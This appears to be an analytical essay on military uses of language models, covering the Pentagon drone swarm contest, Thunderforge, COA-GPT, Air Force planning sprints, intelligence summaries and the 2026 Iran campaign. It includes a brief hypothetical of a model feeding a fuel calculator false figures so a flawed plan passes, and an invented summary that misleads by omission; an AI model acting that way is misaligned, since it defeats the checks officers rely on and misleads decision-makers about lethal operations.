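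A defense official said in the contest announcement that the interface would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". The first phase involved only software. Later phases were to use real vehicles and to cover sharing information about targets and, finally, "launch to termination".

Manson reported that at least two successful entries included OpenAI's technology. The defense contractor Applied Intuition led one of them and would supply the swarm interface, while Sierra Nevada Corporation would handle integration and Noda AI would provide the software that controls the drones. Two unnamed people told her that OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, with no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorizing targets. A graphic in the team's submission described OpenAI's part more broadly, as "command-and-control",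 and placed it between the human operator and the machines.

OpenAI called its involvement cursory. A spokesperson said that it had submitted no bid of its own, that two partners had chosen to use its open-source model, and that if one of them won, OpenAI would make sure any use complied with its policies. That would be difficult because a partner can run and alter the model on its own computers. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026), OpenAI cited cloud-only deployment as a safeguard against its models powering autonomous weapons, but a downloaded model has no such safeguard.

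Other AI companies also sought roles in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. Anthropic proposed using Claude to translate orders and coordinate drones, without autonomous targeting, but was not selected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google passed the first selection but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI sought a wider role than OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

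The Pentagon's sample order was "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east". A USV is an unmanned surface vessel, and a pod is presumably a group of them. In an invented format, the order should become something like this:

```
action:      move
units:       all USV pods
measured from: each pod's current position
bearing:     090 degrees
distance:    5 km
```

The officer never said where to measure from, so the model has to fill in the third line. Suppose it writes "command ship" instead. Every pod heads for the same point, five kilometers east of the ship, and a pod that is already eight kilometers east sails three kilometers west. A program that checks only the format would accept the command, because every line contains a permitted value. The officer could catch the mistake if the screen showed her the destinations before the vessels moved.

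Speech recognition can add errors before translation begins. In a company summary, TDI Novus, which developed speech recognition for Navy vessels, listed heavy accents and non-standard phrasing among the more complex cases it had yet to test.

Even so, this is one of the narrowest jobs a language model can have. The officer can say anything, but the software can reject any output that isn't on a short list of commands. Testers can measure the model's error rate by recording several thousand orders, writing down the correct command for each and counting how often the model's output differs.

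But the contest asks for more than distances and directions. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to use plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*. To carry out an order such as "keep the strait clear until noon, and protect the tanker first", somebody has to decide which boats go where, what counts as clear, and what to do about a fishing boat that doesn't answer the radio. If the model makes those choices while producing the commands, it is planning the operation, even if the contract describes its task as translation.

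Some defense officials shared this worry and told Manson that generative AI should be limited to translation and should not control the drones' behavior. Several people familiar with the contest were also concerned about models turning speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop. Jamming adds to the risk because an operator who loses contact with the drones may have no way to correct a badly translated order. The drones then have to coordinate on board, a problem that TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* discusses.

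The contest, planned for six months, was still running on 19 November 2026, ten months after its launch. Evaluators were testing entries live and eliminating companies that failed a round, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. They were checking whether the software reduced operators' workload and could handle different kinds of vehicles. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the contest ends.

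## Drafting military plans: Thunderforge and the course-of-action trials

Staff officers usually work out the details of a commander's goal, such as keeping a strait clear until noon, and present them as a set of possible plans called courses of action. A language model can write a course of action in seconds. Since 2024 the American armed forces have tested and commissioned software to speed up this planning, though not all of it uses language models.

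### How a staff makes a plan by hand

The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. Suppose a commander has orders to take a tank force across a river with four bridges and seize a hill on the other side.

The staff first analyzes the mission. It works out what the higher headquarters wants, gathers what it knows about the terrain, the enemy and its own units, and lists constraints, such as a deadline or a bridge too weak for tanks. The commander then gives guidance, for example that keeping tanks intact matters more than speed.

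Next, the officers develop options. One might send the whole force over the northern bridge, and another might fake an attack there and cross in the south. Each option must meet four conditions, which *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) lists in its instructions to a language model. It must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, gain enough advantage to justify the losses and risk, accomplish the mission, and differ significantly from the other options.

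The staff then wargames each option. One officer moves the tanks on a map, another plays the enemy and responds, and the first officer counters. The staff may discover that two battalions need the same road at the same hour, or that the artillery can't reach the far bank. Afterwards the officers compare the options on criteria such as speed and expected losses. The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work. Once the commander approves a plan, the staff writes the orders for every unit.

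A language model can help with nearly every step. It can summarize the higher headquarters' order, draft the options, play the enemy, fill in the comparison and write the final orders. Drafting the options is probably the safest of the central steps to hand over, because officers still test them. If the same model also runs the wargame, it may miss the same flaws it missed when drafting, such as a weak bridge.

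### Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit awarded a prototype contract for planning software called Thunderforge on 5 March 2025. It chose Scale AI to lead the project, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Scale AI would contribute its agents, Anduril its Lattice platform and Microsoft its language model technology.

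Thunderforge's first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, where the Defense Innovation Unit already had staff. These headquarters direct American forces across whole regions, so their plans are far larger than a plan for a river crossing. Defense One (2025) reported that Thunderforge's tasks included "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment", and that the contract's value was not public.

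The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, describes agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. This would presumably work as a loop in which a planner describes the aim, an agent drafts a plan, a simulation plays it out, and the agent revises the plan based on the result before the planner sees it.

The value of such a loop depends on the simulation. One that tracks fuel, ammunition and port capacity can reject a draft on logistical grounds, however well it reads. But the Defense Innovation Unit also promised "interactive agent-based wargaming". If that means language models play both sides, the wargame mostly tests one model's text against another's. The opponent's behavior would then need testing too, since researchers have seen language models escalate simulated crises.

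Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) calls the project the Pentagon's flagship program for using AI in military planning and operations, and says that such uses need careful human supervision. All these descriptions date from around the time of the award, so they are evidence of what the partners planned to build, not of how well it works. Losey's *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 a top Air Force official was still predicting that AI would transform wargames in general in the years to come.

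### COA-GPT

An older experiment is more useful for seeing how the drafting step works. Goecks and Waytowich, of the Army Research Laboratory, published COA-GPT in February 2024 with the complete instructions they gave the model. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that are now long out of date, so the scores are too, but the set-up shows clearly what the model is given and what kind of plan it produces.

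The test was a river crossing much like the one above, on a custom map in the strategy game StarCraft II. The friendly force had 16 units, including nine armor and two aviation units. It had to cross at least one of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map.

The researchers did not retrain the model, and supplied all its information about the battle in the prompt. The prompt began with an instruction to act as an assistant to military commanders. A few lines of doctrine followed, naming the standard forms of maneuver, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the basic types of offense and defense. The prompt then described the mission and the terrain in words, with coordinates for each bridge, and listed every unit on both sides by identification number, type, side and position. In a second version, the model also received a satellite image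 with the forces drawn on it.

The model had to provide a name for the plan, a short explanation of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit. It could order a unit either to move to a point, fighting any enemies it met on the way, or to attack a specific enemy unit. Software translated the orders into game commands, and each unit followed its order for the whole battle.

A program could reject any order that wasn't on the list, as with the drone swarm commands, but the model's explanation of its plan was much less constrained. The researchers told the model to explain why its plan was feasible within the available resources, but the list of units contained nothing about fuel or ammunition, so the model had to justify the plan without that information.

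A commander could change the plan by typing a comment. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same two comments every time. The first was an instruction for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second was an instruction to send only the scout unit to one named bridge and to split the other ground units into two groups, which would advance on the enemy's two artillery units. The model followed both, but by the second comment the human had decided where nearly every unit should go, so the scores after it partly reflect the human's decisions.

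A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and for each retreat over a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. They compared the results with published scores for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by playing the scenario repeatedly. The best of these programs had needed 112,000 simulated battles. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

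Without comments, the text-only version beat all the earlier programs on average. The version with the satellite image, which also used a different model, only matched them. Comments raised the scores and made them more consistent, and the best version scored 3.4 percent below the human expert.

Those scores seem close, but the scoring system penalized losses only lightly. A tank unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy and is then destroyed still earns 10 points. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after human comments, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemies. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because COA-GPT gave its orders only once, at the start, whereas the expert and the older programs could react throughout the battle. If so, COA-GPT's losses were due to the limits of the set-up as well as the quality of its plans.

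The 50 runs are also weaker evidence than they appear. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so running one plan ten times produces much the same battle each time, and each version's score rests mainly on five plans. The enemy was also easy to plan against. Its ground units drove to fixed positions by the crossings and fired on anything in range, its aviation flew a fixed patrol, and it never blew up a bridge or set a trap. The researchers named a more realistic opponent as future work.

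### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has run larger trials with officers. It calls them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, and holds them in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. The participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign their tasks during a fight.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how the battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. Software teams then spend two weeks writing programs to help the managers and testing those programs in similar scenarios. In 2025 each sprint covered a single type of decision.

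In the first sprint, in April 2025, the software had to suggest possible actions toward an object on the map, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the software. It also reports that the programs generated three times as many valid solutions and made errors at about the same rate as humans.

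The July sprint was about choosing weapons for a target. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is 400 times as many plans per minute. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, gave much lower figures, saying that recommendations came sixteen times faster and that there were thirty times as many solutions. The two officers can't have been measuring the same thing. Ohlund may have included some of the time people spent on the decision.

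Ohlund and Claude also described the quality of the plans differently. Ohlund said the software's error rates were comparable to humans'. In one company's case, he said, a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a human would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he gave the example of the software proposing infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. An officer could easily miss such a mistake, because the weapon, aircraft and target might all be sensible choices on a clear day.

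Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If three in ten were invalid, as with the company Ohlund mentioned, each problem would have about 90 invalid solutions. The programs ranked their solutions, so nobody had to read all 300, but the usefulness of the results then depends largely on whether the ranking puts the invalid ones at the bottom.

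In the third sprint, in September 2025, the software had to produce fuller courses of action, including supporting aircraft, refueling and timing. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically needed about 19 minutes, and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software needed less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best program's options met the same standard.

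Those are the most favorable figures in the series, and Ohlund attached caveats to them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the participants under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman who had two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. People and programs received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages in all, but the developers of the best program had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form it could use. Ohlund said that none of the programs was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

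The comparison also sets the best of several programs against typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best program with the best human team, or the average program with the average team. The 48 percent figure also makes the earlier results look less reassuring. If half of people's plans can fail on a hard problem, software whose errors are "on par" with theirs may still produce many bad plans.

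The September test only partly covered weather, which had caused problems for the software in July. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so organizers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the best program would have avoided infrared weapons under cloud. Ohlund also said that his team had observed no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but a plan with no invented facts can still omit an important fact.

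The headline times for the second and third sprints cover the software's work but not the checking that Claude considered necessary. Checking ten plans at three minutes each would take an officer half an hour, longer than the 16 minutes people took to write three plans of their own. The time saved depends heavily on how many plans the officer reads and how thoroughly.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three tasks in one experiment. One program suggested actions, a second matched weapons to them and a third built the courses of action. The programs came from separate companies and passed data to one another. According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one captain said his team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken without the software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported in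 July that the data was still being analyzed. Neither account gives what share of the plans were workable.

That share matters more once programs work in sequence. If three programs are each right 90 percent of the time, 73 percent of the final plans will be sound, assuming that errors are independent and no later step catches an earlier mistake. At 97 percent per step, the figure is 91 percent. The old manual handovers gave someone a chance to stop a bad match before another program built a plan around it.

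The Air Force announced the end of another sprint on 8 September 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* does not report times or the share of plans that were workable. In the same article, Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make it harder to agree on what counts as a valid plan.

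### Were the programs language models?

For most of the programs, outsiders can't tell whether a language model was used. The Air Force asked reporters not to name the companies, and it let developers choose their methods. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the invitation to the July sprint, called for a ranked set of matches between weapons and desired effects, and its task description doesn't mention language models. Software can produce such a ranking by mathematical optimization alone.

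At least one company used large language models somewhere in its system. Raft said that it had demonstrated two connected products at a sprint, according to Defense and Munitions. One combined data, agents, and large and smaller language models, while the other, StarSage, served as the "decision engine". Raft claimed that StarSage identified and responded to hostile formations correctly 99 percent of the time, in under two seconds. The language models may only have processed chat messages and radio traffic, while another kind of program chose the response. Ohlund's warning that language models may not recognize military jargon and acronyms suggests that other teams used these models or were considering them.

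The sprints are therefore decent evidence that software can speed up tactical planning, but very weak evidence about language models. COA-GPT provides direct evidence about a language model, but from a game. Neither supports the claim that a language model has outperformed a trained staff at planning a real operation.

### A fluent plan without enough fuel

Suppose a language model drafts a plan for air support at the river. Two jets will fly 600 kilometers to the crossing, wait 20 minutes while artillery suppresses the enemy's air defenses, attack the troops guarding the bridge and fly home. The plan ends, "Fuel is sufficient for the round trip."

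Each jet carries 4,500 kilograms of usable fuel and must land with 500 kilograms in reserve. With invented but simple consumption figures, the sum for one jet is:

| Part of the flight | Fuel |
|---|---|
| 600 km to the crossing, at 3 kg per km | 1,800 kg |
| 20-minute wait, at 30 kg per minute | 600 kg |
| 600 km back | 1,800 kg |
| Reserve | 500 kg |
| Total | 4,700 kg |

The wait leaves the jets 200 kilograms short of fuel, which makes the plan unworkable. The sentence about fuel is still true, because the flight there and back would need only 4,100 kilograms, including the reserve.

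The plan contains no false statements, so to catch the mistake a reviewer has to notice that the wait uses fuel, look up the consumption and do the calculation. An experienced pilot might do this out of habit, but an officer with nine other plans on the screen and a commander waiting for an answer might not, especially as the plan appears to have accounted for fuel already.

A separate fuel calculator adds up the fuel needed for the distances and the waiting time, and rejects any plan that exceeds the limit. It does this the same way every time, and testers can check it against thousands of routes with known answers. It passes all three tests of narrowness. A current language model can do the same calculation, but it may not do so unless asked, and even then it may leave out the waiting time again.

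The calculator should also run automatically on every plan. If the model controls when the calculator runs and which numbers it receives, the model can enter 1,200 kilometers and no waiting time, and the calculator will approve the wrong flight. To prevent this, the calculator can take its numbers from the same fields that will become the pilots' orders.

Checks like this can also catch human mistakes. In the sample plan that Goecks and Waytowich gave their model as a template, the order listed under an aviation unit has the identification number of a mechanized infantry unit. A reader can easily miss the mismatch between the two ten-digit numbers, but a program that compares them would flag it.

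Ryan Tseng, president of the defense company Shield AI, recommended a similar separation for aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told an Air Force conference in 2025 that developers should keep language models apart from flight controls and other critical systems to limit the damage a model could do. At the same event, Major General Luke Cropsey argued for giving AI restricted tasks at first, while officers still have a good sense of what the result should look like.

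After the first two sprints, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts them, told DefenseScoop that some of the software's wrong answers occurred because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A human planner would have thought of the weather unprompted. A calculator catches only the problems it is programmed to look for, so one that checked only fuel would have approved the infrared weapons under cloud as long as the jets could get home.

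## Summarizing intelligence: the Marine, transport and Israeli cases

Armed forces also use language models to summarize the day's reports. Officers ask for summaries because they lack the time to read everything, and their decisions then depend on what the summaries contain. This use therefore carries risk, although it seems safer than drafting a plan because a summary doesn't commit anyone to a course of action.

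### Marines in the Pacific

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a crisis response force that travels by ship, spent much of 2024 in the Pacific. After returning, its officers described their AI tools to reporters (DefenseScoop, *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*, 2025).

Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, said the unit received many situation reports, which are routine messages about where units are and what has happened. The staff used a generative model, which Castro did not name, to summarize them on both unclassified and classified systems. Captain Kristin Enzenauer, a space operations officer, described a second tool, from the American company Vannevar Labs, that found and summarized mentions of the unit in foreign media. The staff presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly".

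The media tool had the narrower job of answering one standing question about one kind of source. It could still miss a foreign newspaper article that mentioned "American marines aboard the Boxer", the unit's ship, without naming the unit. Missing such an article would probably do little harm on a deployment made up largely of exercises, but missing a line from a situation report, such as one about a damaged landing craft, could matter much more.

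Neither officer gave a figure for the time saved or for how often the summaries were wrong. Colonel Sean Dynan, who had commanded the unit, called its use of AI "the tip of the iceberg" and saw more room to use it in supplying ships and troops. Vannevar Labs (2025) repeated Enzenauer's description on its website. Lieutenant General Melvin Carter, the Marines' deputy commandant for information, wrote in guidance from December 2024 that such tools could make decisions more accurate, and told commands to set up teams to assess them. The deployment is evidence that officers found the summaries good enough to show their commanders, which is a much weaker standard than accuracy.

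Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, criticized the military's rush toward generative AI in general. She argued that language models are highly inaccurate in tasks that require precision, and that people checking the models' output can't be expected to catch every mistake. The Marines published nothing that would confirm or refute her claims.

### Transportation Command in the Iran war

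US Transportation Command moves troops, cargo and patients for the whole American military. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reported that the command had recently begun using MSS. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command put data scientists and engineers next to the officers in its operations center for the first time. Officers brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to build a working prototype of a solution in MSS.

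In *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, said the embedded experts built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. Samuelson is the only source for that number, and The Vanguard USA, a news site, found no second independent report of it. It is also unclear how many of the apps used a language model, since they included dashboards, which can simply display data.

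Two of the tools wrote summaries. The first was for Transcom's political advisor, who had to keep up with hundreds of pages of diplomatic cables from the State Department. The tool collected the cables and summarized those likely to affect Transcom's work, such as ones about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Even mediocre summaries are useful, because the advisor may see an urgent cable hours earlier. But if the tool wrongly leaves out a cable, the advisor might not read it at all.

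The second tool gave the commander, General Randall Reed, a morning summary of the previous 24 hours, including how many movements had taken place and how many were late. Samuelson said the summary took about 15 seconds, and that it used to take "a team of probably four to five people hours", probably meaning that four or five people each worked for hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's speed, because the tool had been going through the data all day and the 15 seconds cover only the final answer. He gave no figures for how often the summary was right.

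Much of that summary consists of counts, which should be left to ordinary software, as should the fuel calculation for the two jets. But Samuelson did not say whether a database query or the language model counted the late aircraft.

Other apps combined data on munitions use to predict demand, or filled gaps in data about fuel and the condition of aircraft and boats, according to The Vanguard USA. About half of the 33 apps are still in use. The rest may have worked badly or addressed questions that stopped mattering after a few weeks. Central Command's dashboard now displays data feeds built at Transcom, so an error in one can reach a commander outside Transcom.

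Transcom also used agents to assess airfield capacity, which was its first operational use of them. On 2 March Spain barred the Americans from using its bases for the campaign, and more than a dozen tanker aircraft had to leave. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Samuelson told Air & Space Forces Magazine his staff then asked the AI tools how much capacity other airfields had. A summary of an airfield report would not have been enough, because the answer depended on the space already taken and on how many tankers were coming.

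For work with several agents, the team used AI Hivemind, a Palantir product available in MSS. According to a marketing page from 10x Partners, the commercial version first sets out the requirements, constraints and risks. Several specialist agents then propose solutions in parallel, "skeptic" agents criticize each proposal and force revisions, and a last stage compiles a plan. The investor newsletter Stock Market Nerd adds that Hivemind connects directly to a company's data and Ontology. The MSS version may well work differently.

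If it does work this way, the skeptics are a real safeguard against a badly reasoned proposal but much less useful against a bad summary. If every agent receives the same digest of a cable and the digest omits a condition on overflights, no skeptic can detect that a proposal violates it. The Vanguard USA also reports that Hivemind "retrains" agents, which could mean changing a model's parameters or just rewriting its instructions. In both cases the agent would need testing again.

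### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications, trained its own model. +972 Magazine, the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian revealed the project in a joint investigation in March 2025. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using the model.

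The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it monitored. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said such a chatbot could tell an officer whether two people had ever met or whether someone had ever committed a particular act. Such an answer in effect summarizes one person's calls and messages, which may number in the thousands. Some of Goshen's employees worked on the project as reservists. The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reported that the unit hoped the tool would transform its spying.

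Commercial models had two drawbacks for this work. OpenAI refused to let the unit run its model on an internal, offline system, although the army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader in a 2024 lecture, said the available models also handled only standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents. People speak dialect on the phone. The Jerusalem Post reports that the unit trained its model mainly on Palestinian Arabic but also on Lebanese dialects.

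One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The investigation also mentions millions of intercepted conversations. Ten million conversations of 500 words each would come to only 5 billion words, so either the unit had many more conversations than that or most of the text came from elsewhere. Calls of no intelligence value were also useful for training, since hardly any spoken Arabic is available online. A source gave the example of someone telling a friend to come outside because they were waiting by the school.

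The investigation includes warnings about errors but no measured error rate for the new model. Goshen said that answers from language models often make no sense. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called the models "guessing machines" whose guesses could end up incriminating people, and Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at Oxford, expected false connections with serious consequences. The 10 percent error rate in the article is for Lavender, a different program that the army used to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants.

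The army did not answer the reporters' specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the information. It said that professionals lead a rigorous process for any use of technology "to ensure maximum accuracy of the intelligence information", but it gave no test results.

The smaller language models that Unit 8200 already used are better documented. These classify messages, transcribe conversations, translate them into Hebrew and support keyword searches. Two sources said the army uses them to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Another described a model that picks out people whose words suggest "troublemaking". Commanders in the West Bank can use the translations to choose people to arrest, without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centers. Intelligence sources said arrests have become significantly more frequent as a result.

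Even an accurate model can produce a list of mostly wrong names when the people it is meant to find are rare. Suppose a model screens the calls of a million people, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack. If it flags 90 percent of the planners and 1 percent of everyone else, the list will have 900 correct names and 9,990 wrong ones, so about 92 percent of the people on it are not planning an attack.

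Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that accuracy was not the most pressing problem in the West Bank. Several said that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, a renewable six-month prison term without charge or trial. One recalled that sometimes a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month". This weakens the idea that narrowness keeps a system safe. A model that only labels messages is far narrower than a chatbot, but it can still do a lot of harm when there are enough intercepted calls and the threshold for arrest is low.

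In September 2025, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to technology used to store intercepted calls because the storage violated Microsoft's terms of service, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). It is unknown whether this decision affected the language model.

### How a summary misleads without inventing anything

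Suppose officers considering a strike on a farmhouse receive this invented report. The caller in the third line speaks a dialect in which "rocket" is also slang for a motorbike.

1. 06:40. Drone: a man carried a long object into the farmhouse at grid 4417. Object not identified.
2. 09:15. Informant, first contact, reliability unknown: "Karim H. keeps weapons at a farmhouse near the river."
3. 11:30. Intercepted call, speaker calls himself Karim: "The rocket is in the shed. Come for it tonight."
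4. 13:05. Drone: a woman and three children entered the farmhouse. Not seen leaving.
5. 13:20. Local register: two men named Karim H. live in the district. One repairs motorbikes.

An officer asks for a summary of the evidence about weapons, and a language model writes:

> An informant reports that Karim H. keeps weapons at a farmhouse near the river. Drone footage from this morning shows a man carrying a long object into the farmhouse at grid 4417. In an intercepted call, Karim said that the rocket is in the shed and asked the other speaker to come for it tonight.

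A more careful summary would be:

> It is not confirmed that there are weapons at the farmhouse at grid 4417. A man carried an unidentified long object inside. An untested informant says that Karim H. keeps weapons at a farmhouse near the river, possibly a different one. A caller named Karim mentioned a "rocket", which can also mean a motorbike here. One of the two local men named Karim H. repairs motorbikes. A woman and three children entered at 13:05 and may still be inside.

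Each statement in the first summary comes from the report, but together they make a far stronger case for a strike than the report does.

The worst omission is the family in the fourth line. The officer asked about weapons, so that line was irrelevant and the model did what the question required. Summaries of Transcom's cables could omit important details for the same reason. If a country permits overflights except by aircraft carrying munitions, a summary that mentions only the permission is true but could still lead someone to route a loaded aircraft through that country's airspace.

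The first summary also omits that the informant was untested and that nobody identified the object. Qualifiers like these are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. A summary could also hide the ambiguity in Captain Enzenauer's "biweekly", which can mean twice a week or every two weeks, by choosing one meaning without noting the other. If an assistant saves the first summary in the farmhouse's record in MSS, the next summary may lose more of the uncertainty and call the building a "reported weapons store".

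The man with the long object, the man the informant named and the man on the phone could be three different people, but they read as one because the summary calls them all Karim and puts the sentences side by side. A program can also make the opposite mistake and split one man into two, particularly with Arabic names, which people spell in many ways in other alphabets. Either mistake could cause a chatbot to give officers the wrong answer about whether two people have ever met.

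The most damaging word in the summary, "rocket", is a correct word-for-word translation. An Arabic speaker who doubted the translation could listen to the call, but a commander who reads only the Hebrew would first need a reason to doubt it, and would then have to ask someone else.

Sometimes the reader isn't allowed to see the original. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May 2026 that AI "bots" had converted top secret intelligence to the secret level and delivered it to aircrews within two to three seconds. People would have needed 20 to 30 minutes, according to Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026). Conley credited the tool with saving many aircraft but did not say whether it used a language model. Lowering the classification usually means removing details, and a pilot cleared only for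 the secret version can't look up what was removed.

### What an error rate would have to measure

Tests of summarization often count the statements in a summary that its source does not support. By that measure, the first farmhouse summary has an error rate of zero. Another method counts how many of the facts the reader needs are missing. The officer needs at least five: nobody identified the object, the informant is untested, two men share the name, "rocket" may mean a motorbike, and a family may be inside. The first summary omits all five, so its error rate by this measure is 100 percent.

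None of the officials in the three cases gave a rate for invented statements or for omissions. Results from public tests would be a poor substitute, especially if the tests used news articles. A news story usually puts the most important fact first, in full sentences written for a general reader. Situation reports are terse and full of acronyms and grid references, and the crucial fact may be three words at the end of the fourth line. Intercepted calls are even harder to summarize, because the speakers assume knowledge that an outsider lacks. A low rate of invented statements in news summaries would be weak evidence of a low rate in military summaries, and almost no evidence about omissions.

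A useful test would need old reports whose outcomes are known. Intelligence officers would mark in advance the facts that could have changed a decision, and others would count how many of them each summary kept. The test should include summaries written by people under the usual time pressure, because tired analysts leave things out too. It would also have to fix the length of the summaries. The more careful farmhouse summary is about as long as the report, which hardly matters when the report is five lines, but neither a model nor an analyst can keep every qualifier from 500 pages.

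## The 2026 Iran campaign

The United States and Israel started bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days, and the officers who planned it used Maven Smart System, which included Claude. This was probably the largest use so far of a language model alongside targeting software. Claude's contribution is hard to judge because the published figures don't separate it from that of the older software, the aircraft or years of planning.

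### The target counts

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Two days later Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets in less than 100 hours. Israel National News reports that they used more than 2,000 munitions in those strikes.

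The total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and more than 13,000 by 6 April, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). These totals give the following rough daily rates:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 100 hours | nearly 1,000 | about 300 |
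| 4 to 11 March | about 3,500 | about 500 |
| 11 March to 6 April | about 7,500 | about 290 |

According to Al-Monitor, CSIS gives a similar figure for the later weeks, 300 to 500 targets a day. The rate fell by about two-thirds after the first day, although the officers presumably still had the same software, so something else must explain much of the first day's total.

### What the counts leave out

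This was largely because the staff had done most of the work before the war began. Caine called the attack the result of "months and in some cases years" of planning against these targets, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and a former senior defense official told The Washington Post that the United States had been preparing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. Two people familiar with the planning said many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence. Planners added hundreds more locations in the last weeks before the attack.

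The number of targets struck also depended on the size of the force. More than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave, and ships launched Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to Rudaw, Cooper said the operation involved 50,000 troops, 200 fighters, two aircraft carriers and bombers. The force used just over 2,000 munitions on nearly 2,000 targets, an average of about one per target. With fewer weapons, it would have struck fewer targets, however quickly the staff worked.

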